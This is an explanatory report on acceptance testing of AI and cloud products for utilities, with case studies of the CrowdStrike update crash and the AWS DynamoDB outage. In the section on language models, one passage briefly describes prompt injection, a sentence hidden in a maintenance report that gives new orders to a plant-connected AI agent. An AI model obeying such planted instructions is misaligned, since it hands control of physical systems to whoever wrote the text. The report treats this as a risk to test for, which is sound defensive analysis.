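# Testing AI-enabled and cloud-based products before they enter critical infrastructure

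## How industrial systems are tested, and what AI and cloud products change

Critical infrastructure consists of the services a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, transport and hospitals. Computers operate much of the equipment behind these services. Before a utility lets a new device run a pump or a circuit breaker, engineers test it against a written specification, first at the manufacturer's factory and again at the site where it will be used. Industry developed these tests for equipment that runs a fixed program on site and changes only when an engineer changes it.

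Utilities now also buy products that do not fit this description. An AI-enabled product uses a model learned from data to shape an output or action, such as a demand forecast or a chemical dose. A cloud-based product needs a remote service, run by its vendor or a cloud provider, for control, data or updates. Many products are both. AI and cloud products can fail in ways that a wiring check or an alarm test will not find, so a buyer has to work out which test would find the fault and whether it can afford that test.

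Engineers in this field distinguish safety, which is freedom from physical harm, from security, which is protection of systems and data against misuse. A chlorine pump that overdoses because a valve has stuck is a safety failure. A stranger who logs in with an operator's password has breached security, and also threatens safety if they change the chlorine dose.

### A chlorine loop, from sensor to shutdown

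Operational technology (OT) refers to computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the systems that dose chlorine at a drinking-water plant. The dose has to stay within a narrow range because too little chlorine leaves harmful microorganisms alive and too much creates by-products linked to cancer and cardiovascular disease, as the IT company Cognizant explains in *Smarter Chlorination* (2026).

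A sensor in the pipe measures how much chlorine remains in the water. It sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment according to a fixed program. The PLC compares the reading with a target, the set point, and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle starts again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this a closed loop in its 2023 guide to OT security, and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. An open loop would hold the pump at a fixed setting regardless of the sensor reading. In manual mode, people control the process entirely.

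Operators supervise the loop through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. It collects readings from many PLCs across a plant or network, displays them, raises alarms and lets operators change the set point. The PLC controls the dosing minute by minute on its own, so dosing can continue if the link to the control room breaks.

Some processes also have a safety instrumented system, a separate system that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. On the chlorine line, it could be a second sensor, a separate logic unit and a valve that shuts off the feed. An error in the PLC's program cannot disable it as long as the two are separate. If both rely on one sensor or one power supply, a single fault can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

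### Where AI sits in the plant

Engineers usually draw a plant's computers as a stack of levels known as the Purdue model, with the physical equipment at the bottom and the company's offices at the top. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies sort current and potential uses of AI by these levels.

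| Purdue level | In the chlorine example | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensor, dosing pump | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA screen | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
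| 3: site-wide supervision | Archive of past readings | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning and purchasing offices | Language models and AI agents for office workflows; analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

Predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3. Language models, which generate text in answer to a prompt, and AI agents, software in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, are typical of levels 4 and 5. Language models at those levels may work on data exported from the plant. Outside level 1, nearly every entry describes a use that informs a person and does not act on the equipment.

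The stack also lets a plant's defenders put barriers between the internet and equipment such as pumps, since outside traffic should have to pass through the upper levels first. Vendors are weakening that arrangement. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function, which would put an outside link at the level of the PLC.

### How a plant accepts conventional equipment

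*Automation systems in the process industry* (IEC 62381, 2024), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets out the usual sequence of tests. It applies to water and wastewater treatment as well as to chemicals, paper and cement.

The factory acceptance test normally takes place on the vendor's premises. For the chlorine loop, engineers would feed in every input and check that it appears correctly on the operator's display. They would set off the alarms, make one of a redundant pair of units fail to see whether the other takes over, and shut the system down and restart it. Each problem goes on a punch list with a corrective action, a responsible party and a date. The site acceptance test then checks that the installation follows the applicable codes and instructions, and a site integration test checks that all the parts work together. Commissioning is a separate process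 that starts with water or inert substances (cold commissioning) and then uses the real chemicals (hot commissioning).

Hardware in the loop is a better way than these methods to find out what happens when a sensor freezes during a flood. Engineers connect real controllers to a simulated physical process, so the controllers behave as if they were running a plant but can't affect anyone's water. The simulation has to be accurate enough to trust. As Cognizant points out, nobody can try out new control strategies on a live water network, and the established simulator, EPANET, takes a lot of computation to run repeatedly because it models how water flows and how chlorine spreads and reacts.

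Once the plant accepts the system, its engineers freeze the program version, settings and network connections. Any later change needs a review and a test, and usually waits for a planned outage. NIST advises operators to test every patch under field conditions on a test system, if possible, before installing it. Known security holes stay open until the patches for them are installed.

Separate standards cover safety and security. IEC 61508 covers functional safety, meaning whether a protective function built from electronics and software will work when needed. An assessor examines hardware failure rates and how the developers specified, wrote and checked the software, then certifies the equipment for use up to one of four safety integrity levels. Each level allows roughly a tenth of the failure probability of the level below. A companion standard, IEC 61511, applies this approach to process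 plants. IEC 62443 is the security standard. Its certificates can apply to a vendor's development process, a single component or a complete system, and its security levels are based on the attacker the product should withstand, from someone careless to a skilled team with ample resources. Independent bodies, rather than IEC, issue the certificates.

A product with a security certificate can contain a learned model that computes the wrong dose. On safety, CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the rigorous standards that critical infrastructure requires. The acceptance standard, IEC 62381, expressly excludes advanced process control, which includes model-based software used to direct a process and is the closest conventional equivalent to a learned controller. A buyer who followed the standard's checklists exactly would test the wiring, screens and alarms around an AI dosing product but might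 never test the doses it computes.

### Four assumptions behind the tests

Passing a test is useful evidence about the following years only if the equipment keeps behaving as it did in the test and engineers know exactly which components and versions they tested. Control also has to stay on the site, where they tested it, and changes have to come slowly enough for people to check each one. These conditions never held perfectly. Sensors foul, records of old PLC programs go missing, and CISA notes that statistical modelling and machine learning have been part of infrastructure engineering for many years. But the exceptions were small enough for engineers to manage with maintenance and paperwork.

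The assumption of fixed behaviour is less safe for a learned model. If nobody retrains the model, it will usually keep computing the same dose from the same readings, but a new discharge upstream, a replacement sensor or an unusually warm summer can move conditions away from those in the training data and make it less accurate. This loss of accuracy is called model drift, and no factory test on past data can find it, because the relevant data do not exist yet. A learned model is also harder to check on the day of the test. An engineer can read a PLC program and see that the dose rises with the flow, but a model that averages hundreds of decision trees has no such rule to read. The tester can only sample its behaviour, and the samples may miss the conditions where it fails.

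Retraining is the usual fix for drift, but it produces a new model that has not been through acceptance testing. Some vendors retrain continuously. In 2026, RLCore launched a product for water and wastewater plants that it describes as a "continual learning intelligence layer" working alongside existing controls. Such a product has no final version to freeze, so a tester would have to examine the limits placed on its outputs as closely as the outputs themselves. Shadow mode is a partial solution for any learned model. The product runs on live data without controlling anything, so engineers can compare its doses with those the plant used.

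Language models create different testing problems. CISA explains that their engineers usually build in randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence. Testers have to ask each question many times and report a failure rate, which a conventional pass/fail checklist has no place to record. Reducing the randomness helps only a little, because no one can list every possible input in ordinary language, and a model can also produce a plausible falsehood that an operator cannot easily spot. Models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they follow instructions hidden in material they read. For example, a sentence buried in a contractor's maintenance report might give new orders to an AI agent that can act on plant systems. Acceptance tests for PLCs did not need to cover this, because a sensor input such as a chlorine reading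 cannot give a PLC new orders.

Cloud-based products can break the other conditions even without AI. The vendor may change the software on its servers at any time, so the configuration that passed the site test may no longer be in use a month later, and nothing at the plant would show the change. Control may also no longer be local. In the conventional chlorine loop, operators lose their view if a cable is cut, but the PLC keeps running. If a data centre calculates the dose, the same cut leaves the plant without that calculation. Delay matters too, and CISA lists slower data transmission among the risks of adding AI to cloud-hosted SCADA. One vendor can also update thousands of sites in an afternoon, so a bad update becomes a common-cause failure across utilities that share nothing else.

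At least one of these faults is easy to test for. During the site test, engineers can disconnect the product from the internet, check whether the fallback (the conventional or manual way of running the process) takes over, and see how long the staff can keep it going. They can't learn from this test what next month's update will contain. Industrial systems already relied on remote links before cloud products. NIST describes how losing the microwave link behind a power grid's SCADA system could force a large generator offline and set off a cascade that reaches water treatment. With a cloud-based product, however, someone else owns the remote end and changes it on their own schedule.

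### How far adoption has gone

The published figures come mostly from companies with something to sell, and they count different things. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026. All were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% were doing so with generative AI and 38% with AI agents, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI*. The most mature uses were inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management.

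National Grid Partners, the venture-capital arm of the energy company National Grid, invests in AI start-ups. Its *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* of US utility innovation leaders found that 78% were deploying at least one AI application to manage requests for grid connection. It also found that 84% of organisations need more than a year to take a project from pilot to full rollout, up from 66% in 2024.

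In India, the think tank ENCIS polled 250 professionals from utilities and technology companies and estimated that about 35% of power generators use AI in core operations, according to Down To Earth's *AI adoption in India's power generation sector to rise 65 per cent*. There is less data on water utilities. The equipment maker Xylem estimated in 2025 that around 15% of large water utilities worldwide used AI and forecast 30% by 2026, according to Gadget's *Water management needs AI*. None of these percentages separates products that can move a valve from products that draft maintenance lists, which is the distinction testers most need.

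Much of the activity is on the harmless, or at least the slower, side of that line. Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses AI agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to prepare studies of whether new generators can connect to its grid. AWS says data preparation now takes hours instead of about two weeks. According to T&D World, conventional simulation software still does the analysis and engineers make the final decisions. An error in such a study could lead to a bad investment, but people have months to catch it. They need a record to check, though, and in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

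Advisory products come closer to the process. The chemical company Usalco sells cloud-based support for treatment plants, including a tool that lets operators model a dose before applying it, according to WaterWorld's *Usalco launches digital solutions division to expand AI-driven water treatment optimization*. The operator remains the last check on the dose, but only while operators keep questioning the tool's results.

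South Korea's state water company, K-water, has gone furthest in using AI for control. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, describes a system that reads turbidity, acidity, temperature and conductivity, sorts the raw water into one of ten types, predicts the right dose of coagulant (the chemical that makes dirt clump together) and injects it. Other models set the chlorine. The system repeats the calculation every one to five minutes. By K-water's account, human operators working from laboratory tests and reference tables take more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water. The faster response helps when a storm muddies a river. The Korea Herald's *K-water brings AI water management tech to Vietnam* reports that the system covers 43 large plants and, by the company's figures, saves about 11 billion won a year.

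It is harder to establish how much the system does alone. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, from the Blue Dot Network certification scheme, says K-water's first AI plant no longer relies on manual intervention in a crisis. Yet in May 2026 Asia Today's *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다…휴머노이드 전환까지 추진* described the AI as an aid to staff, with full autonomy as a target for the next four years, and the same newspaper's *사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…'AI 정수장' 물관리 판 바꾼다* placed the plants at level 1 of 3 on K-water's scale of autonomy. A tester would need to settle this first, because a model whose doses take effect unless someone objects needs much stronger evidence than one whose doses wait for approval.

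The crisis claim deserves the most scrutiny. Shin says the models rely on one to three years of historical data. That probably doesn't include a once-in-a-decade flood, which is when the models would matter most. Asia Today reports accuracy above 95% for this sort of operation, but that figure is of little use for acceptance until someone defines a wrong dose and counts how often one occurred in bad weather.

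Other waterworks are following. The city of Daejeon put automatic AI-based coagulant dosing into full operation at one plant in May 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*). In the United States, the Water Research Foundation is sponsoring a full-scale test of machine-learning control for wastewater disinfection, which should also produce a framework for other plants (Water Online, *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning*). K-water has sold its system, including automated dosing, to the Kenh Dong plant in Ho Chi Minh City, which supplies roughly 380,000 households. Good results on Korean rivers are weak evidence of how the system will perform on that plant's water, so its acceptance tests will have to start almost from scratch.

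K-water is leading the work on ISO 25288, an international standard for designing and evaluating AI water-treatment plants. The draft passed its official vote by October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *K-water signs MOU with Austin to share AI water management technology* (2026). If the standard takes effect, buyers will have evaluation criteria that IEC 62381 does not provide, but the company that led the work on them also sells a product they cover.

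## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its customers' Windows computers. No attacker was involved. The file crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024). These were under 1% of the world's Windows machines, but they belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres that had little in common except their use of CrowdStrike.

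The product, Falcon, monitors the computer it runs on for signs of attack. It contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike says the file that failed held matching rules written by its engineers, which are separate from the models. The failure was therefore in a cloud-based product but not in its AI. Water and power companies often run SCADA software on Windows, so a crash like this can leave operators unable to see what their plant is doing.

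### How a data file crashed Windows

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. If an ordinary program makes a memory error, Windows closes only that program, but a memory error in kernel code stops the whole computer and brings up a blue error screen. Security companies accept this risk because kernel code can inspect a new process and stop it before it does anything. CrowdStrike also loads its kernel driver early in start-up to catch malware that launches then.

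CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. Program releases change the software itself. Content updates deliver new matching rules from CrowdStrike's cloud, and an interpreter inside the program applies them. Content updates let the company respond to a new attack technique without changing the kernel code.

In February 2024, version 7.11 of the program introduced a type of rule for spotting attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for this type of rule, but the code that fed data to the interpreter supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to this mismatch. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never looked up the value.

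On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which had a specific criterion in field 21. The company's validator, a program that checks content before release, compared the rule with the definitions file and passed it because both had 21 fields. Delivery began at 04:09 UTC. The next time Windows notified Falcon of named-pipe activity, the interpreter tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It had no check for a position beyond the end of the list, so it treated the data there as a memory address and tried to read from it. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

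Falcon had saved the file on the disk, so when the computer restarted, the driver could load it and crash Windows again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet connected. A technician had to repair each computer stuck in the crash loop in person by starting Windows in safe mode, a stripped-down start-up for repairs, entering a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, and deleting the file.

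### Why the earlier tests passed

CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases for the new rule type on all supported Windows versions, then a stress test on 5 March in an environment with a range of operating systems and workloads. It put one rule into service that day and three more in April, and all of them worked. But every test case and every early rule had a wildcard in field 21, and the stress test used a rule that would match any possible value. Rules like these never make the interpreter read the missing entry, so neither the tests nor the early rules covered the case that later failed.

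The validator could not catch the error because it took the number of inputs from the definitions file that contained it. The same error made both the rule and its check fail, which is a common-cause failure. An independent check would have counted the inputs that the program actually supplied.

Microsoft's certification did not prevent the failure either. CrowdStrike puts each program release through Microsoft's driver tests, which use the content files current at the time. Those tests had finished months before the July rule was written, so they could not have covered it.

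CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that content updates received much less checking than program releases. A program release went through automated and manual testing, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters, and only then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. A content update went through the validator and then to all customers at once, and they could not choose when to receive it. Customers who had stayed two versions behind still received the July file if their version was 7.11 or later.

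The reasons for the difference were speed and CrowdStrike's view that content is configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". That description is accurate, but in this case the data determined which memory address the kernel code tried to read. An update that can change what kernel code does needs testing as if it were code. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* describes a similar failure in November 2025 at Cloudflare, which manages web traffic for other companies. A small change made a configuration file larger than expected, and the file crashed systems across Cloudflare's network.

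CrowdStrike's shareholders, citing former employees, made the harsher allegation that the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". A federal judge dismissed their suit in January 2026 because they had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether the testing was good enough. CrowdStrike, which has an interest in defending its testing, describes plenty of it with one serious gap.

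### What the crashes did to airlines, emergency lines and hospitals

Delta Air Lines says it cancelled more than 7,000 flights and lost about $500 million. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* puts the cancellations at 5,000 and says Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. These figures reflect Delta's recovery as well as CrowdStrike's error. Both CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta turned down their offers of help. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the US government investigated the airline and closed the case in 2026. Delta is still suing CrowdStrike.

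There is much less evidence about emergency calls. Reuters lists 911 lines among the disrupted services, and hospital researchers mention emergency services in several countries, but neither reports how many calls were lost or delayed.

Hospitals are the best-measured case. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues used a system they had built to detect ransomware attacks on US hospitals from outside. The system covered organisations that use Epic's electronic health record software. Every three hours it probed the hospitals' internet addresses to see which machines answered, and every two and a half hours it queried the links through which Epic exchanges records with other software. The team compared 19 July with the two weeks before and after.

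Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) lost at least one service that the scans could detect. The researchers examined 1,098 disrupted services one by one and judged that 239 directly concerned patients. These included staff access to health records, viewers for medical images and fetal monitoring systems. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas. Most of the outages they timed ended within six hours, though about 8% lasted more than two days.

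The study can't show that any patient was harmed. It measured whether machines responded to scans from outside, and the researchers had no confirmation from clinicians that an unresponsive machine meant an unusable service. More than half of the disrupted services were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Some of the outages were probably unrelated to the update. That share looks small for the Epic links, where the scans found 128 failures on 19 July against an average of six a day beforehand. But 460 of the 759 hospitals were counted only because of the address scans, and the results give no similar baseline for those.

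The scans also did not cover hospitals that use other record software, and they had trouble seeing services behind firewalls or in the cloud. In *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (2025), Dennis, Evans and colleagues counted 8,647 crashes among roughly 14,500 devices at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, while the electronic health record itself stayed up. An outside scan could have found the record system healthy while staff at thousands of workstations could not open it. The update arrived just after midnight, which helped because many of the servers that deliver the record system were not in use.

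At ECU Health, only 729 devices, about 8% of those that crashed, needed manual access for repair, although Tully and colleagues write that every affected computer did. Most of the others recovered with a restart once the corrected file was available. Even so, staff first reported crashes at 1:30 a.m., the executive on call did not hear of them until 3:40, and the last command center closed the next morning. ITPro reports that 97% of the affected machines worldwide were thought to be working again by 24 July. If the estimate of 8.5 million affected machines is right, about 255,000 were still down after five days.

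### Tests that would have caught the fault

A single test rule with a specific criterion in field 21 would have crashed a laboratory computer in February. CrowdStrike now creates such a test for every field of every rule type. A simpler check compares the number of fields in the definitions file with the number of inputs in the code when the program is built. The company wrote that check on the day of the outage and put it into use eight days later.

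Both of these tests work only if someone thinks to check the number of fields. A more general test is to load the finished file, exactly as customers will receive it, onto a few ordinary Windows machines and leave them running. This would have exposed the fault even if no one knew what to look for. It would have taken little extra effort, since CrowdStrike already had a test environment with a variety of systems, which it used for new rule types but not for each new rule. The machines need normal activity, because the crash happened only when a program used a named pipe.

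Fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input, is another way to find errors like this. CrowdStrike ran it on this rule type after the outage and began extending it to others.

### A staged rollout, worked through

A staged rollout limits the damage from a fault that testing missed. The vendor releases the update to a few machines, waits, and checks that they are healthy before widening the release. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1%, then 10%, then 100% of the 8.5 million machines it hit, and every machine that received it had crashed, stopping after the first stage would have limited the crashes to 85,000 machines.

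| Share of machines with the file | New crashes at this stage | Total crashes if the vendor stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 10% | 765,000 | 850,000 |
| 100% | 7,650,000 | 8,500,000 |

Stopping the update after a first stage of 1% of the machines would have spared the rest, but 85,000 computers would still have crashed. That is a serious incident, so vendors normally begin with their own machines and a very small group of customers, which engineers call a canary.

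The vendor also has to notice the crashes, and because a crashed computer can't send an error report, it has to look for machines that go offline. CrowdStrike says the number of Falcon installations online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the loss of the entire first stage could pass for ordinary variation in the worldwide total. The vendor therefore has to monitor the updated machines as a group. If nearly all of them go offline within minutes, the problem will be obvious without statistical analysis.

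The damage from a faulty update depends on how the vendor picks the first 1% of machines to receive it. If the vendor picks whole organisations, a few hospitals lose all their machines. If it picks machines at random across all customers, a group like ECU Health would expect about 86 crashes instead of 8,647, and its wards could probably work around them. Random selection can still crash both machines in a redundant pair, such as two SCADA servers that back each other up. The chance that both are in the first 1% is one in 10,000, but the chance that both are in the first 10% is one in 100. An operator who can put the two servers in different stages avoids this risk if the vendor stops the release before it reaches the second server.

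A fault that depends on a date or a rare state of the plant can pass through every stage of a rollout, and it is hard to choose how long to wait between stages. Withdrawing the update works only if the machines can still start and connect, so a vendor needs to test the withdrawal as well as the update.

### Does security content have to go out at once?

Security companies have a good reason to release new detection rules quickly: a rule is most useful in the first hours of an attack, and the customers who get it last are exposed for longest. AI has made speed more important. HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery* reports that Microsoft now uses more than 100 AI agents to search Windows for flaws and expects to issue more security fixes as a result. Attackers can search the same way. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones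 de equipos* notes that in November 2026 CrowdStrike accused a China-linked group of using AI agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

But staging can be quick. If the vendor waits one hour after the 1% stage and two hours after the 10% stage, the last customers get the rule three hours late. At the pace of that campaign, about two organisations would come under attack in that time. The harm from the delay would be greater with malware that spreads around the world in minutes. Still, it is hard to see how it could outweigh millions of crashed computers, some of them in hospitals.

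The July update was not urgent. CrowdStrike describes its purpose as gathering data on possible new attack techniques, and the company had been releasing rules of the same type since March. Delaying most updates by an afternoon would do little harm. For attacks in progress, a vendor could use a faster process, with waits of minutes, and still load every file on a real computer before release.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

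CrowdStrike added the missing check to the interpreter within a week and corrected the validator in August 2024. It says it now tests each new rule in its test environment, releases it in stages with a pause after each, and lets customers decide where and when content updates arrive. It also hired two outside companies to review the code and commissioned a review of its quality process.

Since April 2025, all security vendors have had to meet new Microsoft requirements to keep the right to sign antivirus drivers for Windows, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says these include releasing updates in stages, with monitoring, and tests of the vendor's incident response. CrowdStrike says it meets all the requirements. The threat of losing signing rights gives the rules some force, but neither document describes how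 Microsoft checks a vendor's releases from day to day.

Moving security software out of the kernel has taken longer. A new Windows platform lets vendors run their protections as ordinary programs, so a memory error like Falcon's would crash the security product but not Windows. Microsoft opened a private preview in mid-2025 and made the platform generally available on 17 November 2026, as it announced in *What's next*. Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in early 2027 in addition to its kernel protections, according to ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*.

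Vendors have reasons to hesitate before moving security software out of the kernel. Experts told Channel Dive in March 2026 that software outside the kernel detects a new process only after it has started, which may be too late to stop a short attack. It also runs more slowly and is easier for malware to disable. Infrastructure operators should therefore expect the risk from security software in the kernel to continue for some years.

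### What operators can control

Before the outage, customers could delay a Falcon program release but not a content update, and many probably didn't know the difference. A buyer can check for this kind of gap during acceptance testing. The vendor should list every kind of update that can reach the machine, including rules, settings and models. The buyer then delays one update of each kind and checks that it doesn't arrive. This test takes perhaps a day, and it would have shown Falcon customers in 2024 that their controls covered only part of the product.

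The control helps only if someone uses it. A water utility might let office laptops take new content immediately, update one of each pair of SCADA servers some hours later, and update the other the next day. The delayed machines lack the newest protection in the meantime, but for a server behind several network barriers, that is usually better than risking the loss of both servers at once.

The utility should also rehearse the repair. Staff can take a spare computer that won't start, find its recovery key, fix it and time the job. At an assumed 15 minutes per machine, ECU Health's 729 hands-on repairs would have taken about 180 hours of work, and a repair at a pumping station an hour's drive away would take far longer than 15 minutes. Staff may also find that the recovery keys are on a server that runs the same security product and could fail in the same outage.

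Microsoft now offers Quick Machine Recovery, which lets it send a fix to Windows 11 computers that cannot start. The feature is on by default only in the Home edition, so a business has to enable it. A computer also needs a network connection to receive the fix, so the feature won't help a control network that is deliberately cut off from the internet.

Some outages will get past all of this, so the fallback has to run on something other than the failed system. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* describes how clinicians at the large Massachusetts hospital group record patient information on paper when computers are down. Hospitals can practise that in a planned drill. ECU Health had a better fallback by luck, because it had given clinical staff mobile phones a few months earlier. The update crashed only Windows machines, so nurses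 could still use many of the phones to give medication when the workstation beside them was down.

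## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

In October 2025 a fault in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, disrupted services around the world for more than 14 hours. Customers' computers kept working, unlike those crashed by the CrowdStrike update, but many could not reach remote services they depended on. The region, in Northern Virginia, is a group of data centres divided into availability zones, separate sites meant to back each other up.

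### How an address went missing

DynamoDB is a database service that many AWS customers and other AWS services use to store data. A program finds it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the numeric addresses of machines that can take the request. The set of available machines changes constantly, so AWS automated the directory updates.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* explains how the automation failed. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses, called a plan, and another program, the Enactor, copies it into the directory. Three Enactors run independently in three zones so that updates continue if one breaks. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use.

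Late on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. While it worked, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them and began deleting very old ones. At that moment the slow Enactor, relying on a check it had made much earlier, wrote its old plan over the new one. The faster Enactor then deleted that old plan, which was now the live one, and this removed every address for DynamoDB in the region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

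Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. Ordinary tests rarely find one, since each program works correctly alone and the timing rarely causes a problem. A tester would have to pause one Enactor between its check and its write, let another overtake it, and then inspect the directory. This takes little effort, but someone has to suspect that the check can be out of date by the time of the write. A rule against deleting the plan in use would have prevented the outage even if no one had suspected this. AWS turned the automation off worldwide and promised to fix the race condition and add protections before restarting it.

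### Why recovery took so long

Engineers traced the outage to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Most of the disruption came later, as other services tried to recover.

| What recovered | Pacific time | Time since the fault began |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's addresses | 2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min |
| Management of the physical servers | 5:28 a.m. | 5 h 40 min |
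| Network settings for new virtual servers | 10:36 a.m. | 10 h 48 min |
| Normal launching of virtual servers | 1:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min |
| Last clusters of the Redshift database service | 4:05 a.m. next day | 28 h 17 min |

AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. A management program holds a lease on each machine and uses the DynamoDB database to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running continued normally, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

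When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that they timed out again before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting new work and restarting the program's machines, which cleared the queues.

New virtual servers then started without working network connections because the system that distributes network settings was backlogged. Automatic health checks ran on these servers too early, and some failed on healthy equipment. The checks removed working capacity from service and put it back minutes later, until engineers switched off the automatic removal. AWS is building a test of the lease-recovery process, which its existing large-scale tests had not covered well enough.

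The outage also prevented Redshift customers in every region from using one type of login for queries, because the software called a service in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as designed, but a subsystem there returned invalid account data, which locked customers out. The site could bypass that subsystem if it didn't respond, but not if it returned invalid data. DynamoDB problems had also disrupted dependent services in the same part of the United States in September 2015, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts in the US-East Region*.

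### Which essential services suffered

Britain's tax office, HMRC, confirmed that customers had trouble with its online services and said its phone lines were busy as a result, ITPro reports. STV News' *Amazon web services return after global outage* (2025) also names the banks Halifax and Lloyds as affected. United and Delta passengers reportedly had trouble checking in. TechCentral.ie reproduces a list from the outage-tracking site Downdetector that includes the telecoms companies BT and EE, but such a list doesn't show what failed or for how long.

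The most serious reports come from hospitals. In Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025), an unnamed digital chief at a hospital trust says that at least 10 National Health Service (NHS) sites using Oracle systems were in "downtime scenarios" and that trusts went back to paper records. One trust confirmed that the outage had affected it, while NHS England said national services were not affected. The article says the disruption probably affected patient care but gives no example of a delayed treatment or an injury.

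There is even less evidence of harm to physical operations. None of these accounts describes a pump, circuit breaker or train that stopped. Local controllers may have kept plants running, or utilities may have had problems that they did not publicise. The outage is good evidence of how a fault spreads inside a cloud, but we can learn little from it about what would happen to a waterworks that relies on a cloud service to set its chemical doses.

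### Other outages, and larger ones in 2026

Nine days after the AWS outage, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, the network Microsoft uses to route its own and its customers' web traffic. In November 2025, an oversized configuration file disrupted Cloudflare. Both spread across global networks, while the AWS fault began in one region. According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), Cloudflare failed again in February 2026, when a clean-up job misread an empty value as an instruction to withdraw a whole set of network routes. It withdrew about 1,100 before engineers stopped it.

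Microsoft's outage of November 2026 did more documented harm than the AWS one. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and the services that depend on it were down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Hundreds of NHS hospitals, doctors' practices and community services had problems. Some operations were cancelled, and urgent referrals, including cancer referrals, were delayed or otherwise disrupted. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden software defect that surfaced when maintenance, redirected Teams traffic and the North American peak coincided. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and older hardware with fewer processor cores. A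 load test on the newest servers, with realistic traffic and some capacity switched off, would have had a much better chance of catching it.

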